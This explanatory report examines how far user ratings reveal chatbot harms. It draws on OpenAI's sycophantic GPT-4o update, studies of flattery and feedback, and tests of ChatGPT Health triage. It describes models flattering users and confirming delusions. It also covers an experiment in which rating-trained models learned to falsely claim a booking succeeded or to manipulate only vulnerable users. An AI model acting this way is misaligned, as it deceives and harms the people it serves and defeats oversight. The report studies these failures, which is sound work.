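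OpenAI didn't publish the ratings from that weekend, so outsiders can't tell whether the thumbs ratings had also become negative or only the written complaints were. The two can easily diverge, because a thumb rates one answer while a complaint can describe a pattern across many conversations. Someone whom ChatGPT has just called a genius may well click thumbs-up, then see the compliment differently after reading online that it is calling everyone a genius. Outsiders could also turn the complaints into a test. In *Introducing the Glazing Score*, published five days after the rollout was complete, Thacker (2025) presented a sycophancy benchmark that he and a friend had built.

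The rollback restored a version of ChatGPT that still had the problem. This model, known internally as GG, dated from late March, and Sam Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI went back no further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in maths, science and coding. ChatGPT kept a GPT-4o model as its default until August.

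Signs of more serious trouble had appeared before the April update. In March, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but did not yet search conversations for signs of distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases occurred over a period much longer than one weekend, and the reporting can't show how far flattery caused them. The lawsuits over GPT-4o raise the same question.

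Complaints were therefore good at exposing the flattery that irritated people, and much slower to expose the flattery that some people believed.

### What OpenAI promised and what it did

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its review and to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or a bad personality, as grounds for blocking a release even when the A/B results were good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its evaluations and A/B tests, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

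The system cards OpenAI publishes to report its testing of new models show that it kept a good part of this. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that August, reports a sycophancy score based on fixed conversations that resemble real use. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, where lower is better. In April, OpenAI had used A/B tests to find out whether people liked the model. In early A/B tests of GPT-5, it also measured sycophancy in a random sample of answers, and found it was 69% less common than with GPT-4o for free users and 75% less common for paying ones.

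OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score in GPT-5's training, as a reward signal that favoured less flattering answers. Shapira and colleagues propose a similar remedy, a penalty on agreement just large enough to stop it from increasing. A model trained this way may learn to satisfy the scorer without becoming more honest, and OpenAI does not say whether it used an independent scorer for the results. It also gives the fall in prevalence only in relative terms, so readers can't work out how common sycophancy still was.

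Gaps in the new tests became clear after the release of GPT-5. In October, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced evaluations for emotional reliance on the chatbot and for conversations with users who show signs of delusion, psychosis or mania. Neither evaluation had existed when OpenAI released the model it had been offering since August, and only 51% of that model's answers about emotional reliance and 27% of those about mental health were acceptable. An updated model reached 98% and 93%. OpenAI had deliberately picked hard cases, so the August model did not fail this often in ordinary use.

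Later system cards include more measurements but leave some doubt about whether a bad result would block a release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reported a possible worsening in emotional reliance for one of the two models, based partly on A/B tests with wide margins of error. OpenAI released the model while it investigated. It disclosed the problem at launch, as it had promised, but Willison complained that the document contained "vanishingly little detail" about what the benchmarks test.

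In March 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) added simulated conversations with many turns, which are suited to detecting a fault that builds up slowly. The new model did worse than its predecessor on self-harm, and OpenAI released it after finding no increase in bad answers during online trials. Neither this card nor the one for GPT-5.1 includes a sycophancy score, so outsiders can't track the measure OpenAI introduced because of the April update.

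OpenAI has also widened its testing before release. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes how the company collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners and had the new model write new responses to real past conversations. These partners are a narrower group than the volunteers OpenAI mentioned in 2025.

The commercial pressure also remained. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

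### Would a risk assessment have caught it?

OpenAI could readily have identified the risk, since it had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. Its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, already included the instruction "don't be sycophantic", according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

Researchers had also studied the step OpenAI took, training on user ratings. Five months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small open models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). In therapy-style conversations, the models learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who wanted approval for it. When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded such answers, a model learned to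 recognise those users and behaved properly with everyone else.

An assessor who asked what was new in the April update would have found a reward for pleasing users, and could easily have foreseen that it would encourage flattery, which pleases users but harms them. The assessor might still have underestimated the severity. Flattery does the most damage when people seek deeply personal advice, and OpenAI conceded that it had not focused on how many people had started using ChatGPT for this.

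It is less certain that a test would have confirmed the suspicion. Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, thought that OpenAI should certainly have tested for sycophancy, but wondered what the tests would have shown (sjadler, 2025, *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*). Williams and colleagues found that public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change even in their most harmful models, which gives reason for his doubt. But HH was an easier case. It flattered all sorts of people about all sorts of things, and a comparison of its answers to a few hundred ordinary requests for an opinion would probably have shown this. OpenAI would also have needed to set a limit in advance, because the increase might have looked tolerable if it had only compared HH with GG, which was already sycophantic.

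A written assessment would have mattered most when OpenAI was deciding whether to release the update. Its managers had good numbers, but some testers felt uneasy. If the managers had already listed flattery as a hazard, they would have treated the testers' unease as evidence of it. They would not have treated trial users' approval as evidence against it, because flattery earns approval. A named person would also have had to accept the residual risk. That would probably have delayed the update, if the assessment could block a release.

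Even a good assessment might have missed the danger to the small group of users whom flattery can seriously harm, as the experiment with 2% of users suggests. OpenAI learned more about that group after release by examining conversations, a method that did not depend on users complaining. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that later in 2025 OpenAI's safety staff analysed a statistical sample and estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

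## Experiments on user ratings as a measure of safety

A rating records what a user thought of an answer, usually within moments of reading it. Developers can learn of harm from ratings only if the user notices the harm, dislikes it and reports it, and if the harm falls on the user rather than someone else. A more prominent thumbs-down button would bring in more reports from people who have noticed a fault, but it would not reveal harm that users overlook, harm from answers they like, or harm to other people.

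Many users liked the flattery in ChatGPT's update, even though it was harmful. One incident can't show how general the problem is, but researchers have since studied it in controlled experiments and in large samples of real conversations.

### Users prefer flattering advice

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how common flattery is before studying how people rate it. They gave 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, 11,587 requests for advice and descriptions of things a user had done or might do. Another language model classified each answer by whether it endorsed the user's action.

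On ordinary requests for advice, people endorsed the action in 39% of cases, and the models' average was higher, apparently by 48 percentage points. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts where the community had ruled against the writer. The models sided with the writer 51% of the time. For statements about deception, self-harm, law-breaking and similar conduct, they endorsed the action 47% of the time. These rates cover only answers that took a clear side. On the ordinary requests, the typical model took a clear side in fewer than 900 of about 3,000 answers, so most of its advice neither endorsed nor rejected what the user had done.

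Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a critical chatbot.

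People who discussed their own conflict with the flattering chatbot felt 25% more in the right than those who talked to the critical one, and were 10% less willing to make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. Yet across the experiments, participants rated the flattering answers 9–15% higher for quality, trusted their source more, and were about 13% more inclined to return to it.

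A difference of 9–15% is modest, but a company that chooses between two versions by their ratings would still pick the flattering one. The experiments compared approval only with disapproval, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval, so some of the difference may reflect dislike of criticism more than enjoyment of flattery. Nobody knows who was right in the real conflicts, so some of the people who became less willing to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. The imagined disputes are better evidence of harm because outsiders had already judged them.

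In one experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants rated the supposed AI replies lower and trusted them less, but flattery changed their judgement just as much whichever source they were told. A low rating therefore did not show that a reply had failed to influence them.

### Ratings of real Claude conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for something similar in actual use. The researchers, from Anthropic and two other institutions, looked for conversations that might leave users with false beliefs, or in which users handed over their moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude. They had Claude models classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 and summarise the patterns, so that nobody had to read private messages.

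Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort the user's picture of reality, for example by confirming a delusion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would still be 76,000 cases. Risk also varied by subject, with about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showing at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. The classifier's ratings usually came within one level of a human's, but that is a fairly lenient test on a four-level scale, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

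The researchers also classified more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with a moderate or severe risk had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The pattern held across subjects, so it can't be explained just by people rating relationship advice more generously than computer code. This doesn't prove that users preferred the risky answers, since nobody knows how the same people would have rated better ones.

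The researchers also identified conversations in which harm seemed to have already happened. Ratings were again above average when users had apparently adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message that Claude had written and then regretting it. This is consistent with users giving lower ratings once they recognise the harm. Part of the contrast comes from the method, though, because the researchers identified many of the harmful actions by users' expressions of regret.

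Ratings can also mislead a developer about trends. Among rated conversations, the share with at least a moderate risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Claude may have become worse in this respect, or users may have become more willing to confide in it. Sharma and colleagues offer an explanation that requires neither change. As models make fewer obvious mistakes, users have less to complain about, so troubling conversations make up more of what they still rate.

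### Errors that users don't notice

People often consult a chatbot because they don't know the answer, so they are poorly placed to judge its reply. In an experiment in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), participants answered questions with the help of an AI assistant. They got 67% right when the assistant was correct and 25% when it was wrong. But they rated its justifications about equally in both cases, and were slightly more confident in their own answers when it had misled them.

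*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when the assistant gave no explanation or sources, people agreed with 78% of its wrong answers but only 67% of its right ones. They also rated the wrong answers as easier to act on. The researchers deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong, and they caution that the result probably reflects this choice. That caution is fair, but hard questions are also where people most need help.

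In *But it sounded confident*, a study of medical advice, participants often recognised inaccurate advice and trusted it less. How well users spot errors probably depends on how much they know and what the error looks like. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that evaluators became worse at spotting errors as the answers became more fluent and plausible. If the same is true of users, a model that becomes more fluent and plausible without becoming more accurate will get fewer complaints about the same number of mistakes.

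Experiments with set questions may not reflect how people behave when they care about the answer. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, examined about 1,800 real conversations with ChatGPT models from 2023 to 2025 in which the assistant had clearly agreed or disagreed with the user's stated position. Users objected to 20.5% of the disagreements and 8.2% of the agreements. Whether the assistant was right made less difference. Users objected to 12.2% of its mistaken agreements and 7.2% of its correct ones. They objected more often when it correctly disagreed with them (19.3%) than when it mistakenly agreed.

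These figures suggest that a single objection is weak evidence of an error. Suppose the assistant is wrong in 20% of the cases where it agrees with a user. Among 1,000 such cases, users will object to about 24 of the 200 wrong answers and 58 of the 800 right ones. Only about 30% of the objections will concern a real error, not much more than the 20% the developer would find by picking these conversations at random. When the assistant disagrees with the user, the same calculation gives 24%.

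Huang used an AI model to decide who was right and did not plan this part of the analysis in advance. When a different model judged a sample of the disagreements, correctness mattered more, and the 24% figure would rise to about a third. The study also leaves out people who gave up on the conversation.

Developers sometimes test products on simulated users, which are language models playing a person. The main simulator in Huang's study objected to 58% of wrongful agreements, almost five times as often as real users did. A developer who tested a product on this simulator would conclude that users catch most mistakes of this kind, when few real users say anything about them.

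### Harm to someone other than the user

Patients who never see the advice an AI system gives their clinician can't rate it. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 patient records from 16 clinics in Kenya where clinicians had used an AI system in 2024. The panel judged that the system had made an actively harmful recommendation in 115 cases, and in 67 of them the recommendation ended up in the final record. The system also removed a risk from the clinicians' first notes in 118 cases, so it may well have helped patients overall. But the clinicians' opinion of it could not have shown where it was dangerous, because even these trained users had accepted more than half of the harmful recommendations.

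In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the flattering answers were less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel, who was absent from the conversation, or to consider their point of view. When participants wrote to that person, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one. Sharma and colleagues found that when Claude risked distorting a user's beliefs, those beliefs were most often about what somebody else thought or felt. For example, it would label a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only the user's side. The user might well give such an answer a thumbs-up, but the partner might never learn that the conversation took place.

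### How many users give feedback, and which ones

Even users who notice a fault and mind it rarely rate the reply. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied 372 Google developers who used the company's internal programming assistant over nine weeks. The developers sent about 36,000 messages and could rate every reply, but rated only about 200, or 0.6%. About 2% of conversations included at least one rating, twice the rate assumed in the earlier illustration. The general public may rate even less, since these were professionals using their employer's tool and the sample excluded occasional users.

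The people and conversations behind the ratings aren't typical either. Han and colleagues report that hearts in Meta's data clustered in recommendations, personal writing and conversations in which people bonded with the chatbot. A company that trains on hearts therefore learns mostly from its more affectionate users. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that the requests leading to written praise were slightly more toxic than average. Some users praised the model for complying with a request it should have refused, and others encouraged it to go further.

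A user's rating may also differ from what they really think. *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025) compared users' explicit ratings with the opinions the same people expressed when a language model interviewed them. The ratings were much more lenient than the interview opinions and only weakly correlated with them.

Developers can get more feedback from what users write in the conversation than from rating buttons. Nam and colleagues used a language model to judge the tone of each message after the first. It found a positive or negative reaction in about 8% of all messages, more than 13 times as many as the buttons gave. About seven in eight of these reactions were negative. On 150 messages checked by human readers, the model agreed with them 75% of the time, and did better on negative messages than on positive ones.

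Liu and colleagues defined feedback more broadly, counting even a rephrased request. In the 109 conversations they labelled by hand, more than half of the later messages contained feedback, most of it negative. A company that examines messages this way does monitor its product, but it still depends on what users notice, as Nam and colleagues acknowledge. A user may be annoyed by a correct answer they don't understand and happy with one that is subtly wrong.

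### What happens when a model learns from these ratings

A faulty measure becomes more dangerous when the developer also uses it for training. Williams and colleagues, whose simulated users could reward a model for encouraging drug use, also built a simpler test in which the user wanted nothing harmful. The user asked an assistant to book a trip, but the booking system returned an error that only the assistant could see. Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted the error. After training on these ratings, the model often claimed that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of travelling.

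A real traveller would eventually discover that there was no ticket, but might already have given the false confirmation a thumbs-up. When the results of any advice take days or years to appear, users may likewise rate it before they know whether it was good.

The researchers tried two remedies. They first mixed ordinary safety data into the training, which made little difference in the therapy-style conversations even when it made up three quarters of the total. The models still scored better on standard safety tests, so a developer could have mistaken them for safer models. The researchers then had another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking test the assistant stopped lying and instead learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

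The experiment used fairly small models in situations designed to encourage harmful answers, and the researchers decided how the simulated users would rate them. It therefore shows what training does if some people reward harmful answers, but doesn't measure how many people do. Sharma and colleagues' ratings from real users make it more plausible that some do, at least when an answer confirms a false belief, but they don't show that Claude learned to manipulate anyone.

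### Faults that users find well

Before the Claude Code complaints of 2026, users had already exposed other faults that Anthropic's own tests had missed. In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how the company first had trouble telling these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. By the end of the month, the complaints had become so frequent and persistent that Anthropic opened an investigation, which found three separate bugs in the systems that run its models. Willison's blog post about the incident, *Anthropic*, quotes the company's admission that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting". One reason was that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

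Privacy rules also limited which conversations Anthropic's engineers could read, especially those that users had not reported. A complaint was therefore useful because it gave the engineers an example of the fault to look at, which statistics about the whole service could not.

Written comments can also help a model correct a particular answer. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in good answers to difficult questions. In one example, a command to delete inactive accounts was missing a condition, so it deleted every account. They then asked two models to improve the answers, with or without a simulated user's comment. The comment raised the share of errors fixed from 86% to 96% for the larger model and from 43% to 78% for the smaller one.

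With comments from real conversations, the rates rose from 70% to 89% and from 26% to 53%. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers counted an answer as fixed if it did what the user had asked, whether or not the user was right. Human checkers also agreed only weakly with the AI that did the counting. The results cover only about half of the real comments, because the researchers first had an AI model remove those that shouldn't change the answer for everyone, such as a follow-up asking for a pasta recipe to be vegan.

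Don-Yehiya and colleagues selected the real cases in which only the version written with the user's comment had fixed the problem, and asked a strong AI model which version was better. It chose the corrected answer in 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. If these results hold up, a company that relies on AI judges could reject improvements its users had asked for. This might partly explain why Liu and colleagues found that training models on written feedback brought gains on short questions but not on long, complex ones.

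Several teams have combined user feedback with other evidence. In *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot*, a study of a chatbot for people with Parkinson's disease, reviewers read the conversations that had been flagged or had received negative feedback. A check of 100 conversations found a miss rate of 4%, though the sample was small and the true rate could be from about 1% to 10%. The targeted review gave reviewers far less to read than a full review would have, and the extra check let them estimate how much it missed.

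At Meta, Han and colleagues found that their predictor of hearts was good at forecasting how users would react to a new model. Across ten earlier versions, its scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts during A/B tests. But it was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and the two versions of the chatbot trained with it gave unsafe answers to about 12.8% of a set of adversarial prompts, up from 11.4%. A fall in the score may be a good reason to hold a version back, but a rise doesn't mean the version is safe to release. Han and colleagues recommend using the score to decide on releases only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

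Sharma and colleagues tested a broader training signal than raw user ratings, a model that scores answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out answers that would undermine the user's judgement, had Claude answer each one 32 times, and used the scoring model to pick the best answer. Its picks were neither much better nor much worse at protecting the user's judgement than answers chosen at random. The scoring model therefore did not strongly favour harmful answers, as raw ratings might have, but it did not favour safer ones either.

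User feedback is most informative about faults that users can check immediately and have reason to dislike, such as code that won't run, a forgotten instruction or a pointless refusal. Programmers give unusually reliable feedback because they can test an answer, however convincing it sounds. A patient asking about a dose can't do this, nor can someone asking whether a friend has betrayed them. To find harmful answers to questions like these, developers need experts to review a sample of conversations, including ones that users liked, and sometimes need to follow up later to find out what people did with the advice.

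## ChatGPT Health: an independent test after launch

Someone who asks a chatbot whether a symptom can wait usually can't check the answer, and may act on it within minutes. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, it estimated that more than 230 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT about health and wellness. The product was a separate space within ChatGPT where users could connect their medical records and fitness apps, so the chatbot could explain a test result or help them prepare for an appointment.

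### OpenAI's preparation

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) describes two years of work with more than 260 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. The physicians gave feedback on the models' answers more than 600,000 times, and OpenAI says this shaped how urgently ChatGPT tells people to see a clinician. OpenAI also evaluated the underlying model on HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations with marking schemes written by physicians. It then opened the product to a small group of early users outside most of Europe and planned to admit everyone else within weeks.

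This was much more thorough than the review of the flattering update, but the announcement contains no results. Readers couldn't learn how often the product had told someone with an emergency to wait, or how often OpenAI would tolerate that, so they couldn't judge the residual risk. OpenAI also wrote that the product was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment," but people would foreseeably ask it whether to go to hospital, and OpenAI had prepared it to answer.

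### The Mount Sinai test

Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York began testing ChatGPT Health two days after the announcement. Their paper, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), examined the product's triage, meaning its judgement of how soon a person needs care. The researchers wrote 30 scenarios from 21 fields of medicine, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and medical history, and the other added findings such as laboratory results and blood pressure.

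The researchers then varied each of the 60 cases in 16 ways. They changed the patient's race and sex, added or left out an obstacle such as poor insurance, and added or left out a remark from someone else about how serious the symptoms were. This produced 960 responses. Each time, the chatbot had to choose one of four levels, from staying at home to going to the emergency department at once. Three physicians had independently decided the right level from clinical guidelines, and they agreed closely. They accepted only one level for half the cases and either of two neighbouring levels for the other half, which were borderline.

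The results for the cases with one right answer were:

| Right answer | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | 45 (35%) | – | 83 (65%) |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 119 (93%) | 8 | 1 |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 123 (77%) | 2 | 35 |
| Go to the emergency department | 64 | 31 (48%) | 33 (52%) | – |

The 64 emergency responses concern only two illnesses. One patient was having an asthma attack and had used an inhaler four times without full relief. ChatGPT Health under-rated the urgency in 28 of 32 responses. One of these described a raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign that the patient wasn't breathing well enough, but treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. The other patient had diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. ChatGPT Health under-rated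 the urgency of this case in 5 of 32 responses, all to the version that included laboratory results. When given only the symptoms, it recommended the emergency department every time.

ChatGPT Health did much better on textbook emergencies. It recommended the emergency department in all 128 responses about stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the wall of the aorta. Across these and the other two illnesses, it under-rated the emergency in 33 of 192 responses, or 17%. Neither 17% nor 52% is an estimate of how often it would fail real patients, because the researchers chose the mix of illnesses.

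Most of the errors in mild cases were less serious. Where the patient could safely have stayed at home, the chatbot usually recommended a routine appointment, and it sent nobody to an emergency department. Having test results reduced the number of mild cases it over-rated from 61 of 64 to 22 of 64. With a negative test, for instance, it could rule out a bacterial throat infection more confidently. Most people who ask a chatbot about a sore throat have no such test, so the higher figure is probably closer to ordinary use.

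The remarks from friends or relatives had a measurable but limited effect. Some played the symptoms down ("My friend said it's nothing serious") and others raised a false alarm. In borderline cases, the recommendation shifted in 32 of 240 responses with a remark and 8 of 240 without one. Of these 40 shifts, 21 were towards less urgent care. Nearly all the shifts that followed a remark stayed within the range the physicians accepted. In cases that had one right answer and needed a doctor within two days, the remarks didn't make the chatbot more likely to underestimate the urgency. It did so in 15 of 112 responses with a remark and 20 of 112 without.

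Some press coverage made these results sound worse than they were. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026) reported that most recommendations became less urgent when family or friends played down the symptoms. In fact, about seven in eight of the borderline recommendations didn't change. The article also reported that the chatbot had told 64.8% of low-risk people to seek immediate care.

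The researchers found no significant effect of race or sex, but their sample was too small to rule one out. The difference in under-rating between Black and white patients could have been as large as 14 percentage points.

### The suicide-crisis alert

ChatGPT Health could also show a "Help is available" banner with a link to the American suicide and crisis line. The researchers first noticed a problem in the case of a 27-year-old patient who had suicidal thoughts and had considered a specific method. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when the message also contained normal laboratory results, which had no bearing on the danger.

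After a reviewer asked for more cases, the researchers added five more scenarios with suicidal patients, for a total of seven, each in two versions. The banner appeared at least once for only four of the 14 versions, and it never appeared in the 160 responses to the other ten.

Ramaswamy and colleagues describe the pattern as inverted, with the alert more reliable for patients who had not identified a method than for those who had. The results leave little doubt that the alert was unreliable, but they are weaker evidence for this pattern. According to the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, the alert appeared in 16 of 96 responses to patients with active suicidal thoughts and a method, and in 23 of 96 to those with active thoughts but no method. It appeared in 2 of 32 responses to the patient with passive thoughts, the least severe case.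 Nearly all of these alerts came from two scenarios, so a different choice of patients could easily have reversed the pattern.

In all 32 responses to the 27-year-old, whether or not the banner appeared, the chatbot recommended seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours, which the physicians considered acceptable. But a person in crisis at night may need someone to talk to before then.

### Objections to the test

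OpenAI welcomed outside research but said that the study didn't reflect how people use the product. It argued that ChatGPT Health is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, according to Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026). The company added that only a limited number of people had access and that it was still improving the model before a wider release. It also told Pulse, a British magazine for doctors, that it continuously updates the model.

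The objection about follow-up questions is fair, because the researchers told the chatbot to use only the information in the message and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask for more. Frequent updates are a weaker defence, since they can introduce faults as well as remove them, and they also make OpenAI's own earlier evaluations out of date.

OpenAI was also right about the number of users. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) put it at about 40 million a day, but that was OpenAI's figure for health questions across all of ChatGPT. The researchers tested ChatGPT Health during staged access, when OpenAI could still fix it before most people got it. Their test could therefore serve as a check before general release, although OpenAI had not arranged it.

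The journal's reviewers had raised similar doubts. In the *Peer Review File* (2026), one argued that people in an emergency are more likely to call an ambulance than consult a chatbot. The researchers replied that the product is available day and night, including to people in an emergency. Another reviewer pointed out that the 16 variations mostly made little difference to the answers, so the study amounted to fewer than 960 independent tests. The same problem affects the good results. If the 128 textbook responses had been independent, the rule of three would limit the failure rate to about 2%, but they cover only four illnesses.

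Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed criticism in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They gave the original 60 cases, without the 16 variations, to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using the original prompt and three other formats. In one of the new formats, they rewrote each case as a patient might describe it and let the model answer freely. In another, they used the same rewritten message but required a single-letter answer.

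On the four emergency cases, the models rated the urgency too low in 17% of responses with the original prompt, 50% when they answered freely and 21% when they answered with a single letter. The free answers were less alarming than the 50% suggests, though that figure seems to confirm the original finding. For the diabetic patient, the models typically recommended an immediate blood test, same-day care, and the emergency department if the result was high or the patient couldn't do the test. The scale had no level for same-day care, so the AI judges that scored these answers often put them under "within 24–48 hours" and counted them as mistakes.

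Requiring a model to answer with a letter could also make it look worse. In an earlier experiment by the same team with a different asthma case, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the letter for emergency care in 25 attempts, but recommended emergency care all 25 times when it could answer freely. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats. A developer that runs a triage evaluation in only one format can therefore get a score that is far too high or far too low.

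Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, which wasn't available in Australia, where most of them work. Their 17% can't be compared directly with the original 52%, which covers all 16 variations. On the unvaried cases alone, ChatGPT Health had under-rated one emergency in four. The physician who checked a sample of the free answers rated 20 of 23 as safe, but was also a co-author. The same physician doubted that the asthma patient needed the emergency department at all. This doubt is serious because asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 original mistakes.

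The 52% figure should therefore not be read as the share of emergencies that ChatGPT Health misses. It is still true that in January 2026, when required to give a definite answer, the product repeatedly told a patient with worsening asthma that seeing a doctor within two days would be enough, advice that three physicians working from guidelines considered dangerous. A free conversation might have produced better advice, but neither team tested one with ChatGPT Health. This criticism applies less to the finding about the crisis banner, because checking whether the banner appeared did not require interpreting an answer.

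### Later models

OpenAI later reported progress in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026). Physicians compared answers from the newer GPT-5.5 Instant with answers that other physicians had written with unlimited time and internet access. They rated the model's answers higher and found that it missed warning signs or a needed referral less often. The comparison covered only written answers to representative questions, so it doesn't show what patients would do after reading them.

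OpenAI made the health features available to adults across the United States on 23 July. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* reports a press briefing by Ashley Alexander, OpenAI's vice president for health products. She said that the latest GPT-5 models recommended emergency care more than 99% of the time when it was needed and avoided recommending it unnecessarily 99% of the time. This would be a great improvement if the test cases resembled the asthma patient, but the January version might have scored nearly as well if most were like the stroke patient.

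An outside test of breathing problems found more errors. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that ChatGPT-5.5 under-rated the urgency in 7 of 150 responses, including 4 of 50 to high-risk questions. On the high-risk questions, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 8 of 50 responses and xAI's Grok 4.1 in 11 of 50. ChatGPT's 4 in 50 is 8%, but with so few responses the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 19%. High-risk questions aren't all emergencies, so this result doesn't contradict OpenAI's 99%, but it suggests that the weakness with breathing problems had shrunk but not disappeared.

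### Why users couldn't have reported the fault

Healthcare Dive noted at the launch that many patients could struggle to recognise wrong information. Bad triage advice is even harder to recognise, because the answer sounds calm and well explained and may contain no false statement. ChatGPT Health described the asthma patient's condition fairly accurately and misjudged only how long the patient could wait.

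The user also cannot rely on the chatbot to signal doubt. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), researchers gave 15 chatbots 112 written psychiatric cases and asked how confident they were. The chatbots rated 23 emergencies as less urgent than they were, and expressed high confidence every time.

Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells 1,000 people to wait, and one in 100 rates the answer, as in the earlier illustration. The developer gets about ten ratings, most from people who have just been told they don't need to go to hospital. Some of the 1,000 will recover anyway and conclude the advice was good. Others will get worse but may be too ill to return to the chatbot, or may assume their illness took an unexpected turn. People with mild illnesses who see a doctor unnecessarily won't complain much either, since the doctor's reassurance makes the visit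 seem worthwhile.

The harm may become known much later and by another route, such as a lawsuit. Fierce Healthcare reports that in July 2026 a Florida man was suing OpenAI over advice that he says delayed his treatment for a life-threatening blood clot in the lung the year before. He asked the court to stop ChatGPT Health until independent evaluators had found it safe. eWeek's *OpenAI Makes ChatGPT Health Available to US Adults on Web and iOS* mentions a second lawsuit over health advice from an earlier model. Neither report describes a ruling on the allegations.

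OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that, among people with access to ChatGPT Health, more than 70% of health conversations took place outside that dedicated space. Users found it unnatural to go there when, for instance, they were planning meals around an allergy. OpenAI therefore let ChatGPT use connected records in any conversation, with the user's permission. Users could tell whether the product was convenient, but not whether its triage was right.

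OpenAI also monitors real conversations. In June, it reported that the share of health answers with at least one flagged factual problem had fallen by 71% in two months, but it didn't give the original share. A monitor that looks for factual errors could easily miss a factually accurate answer that tells an asthma patient to wait. To catch such answers, a monitor would have to assess urgency, and physicians would need to check a sample of its assessments.

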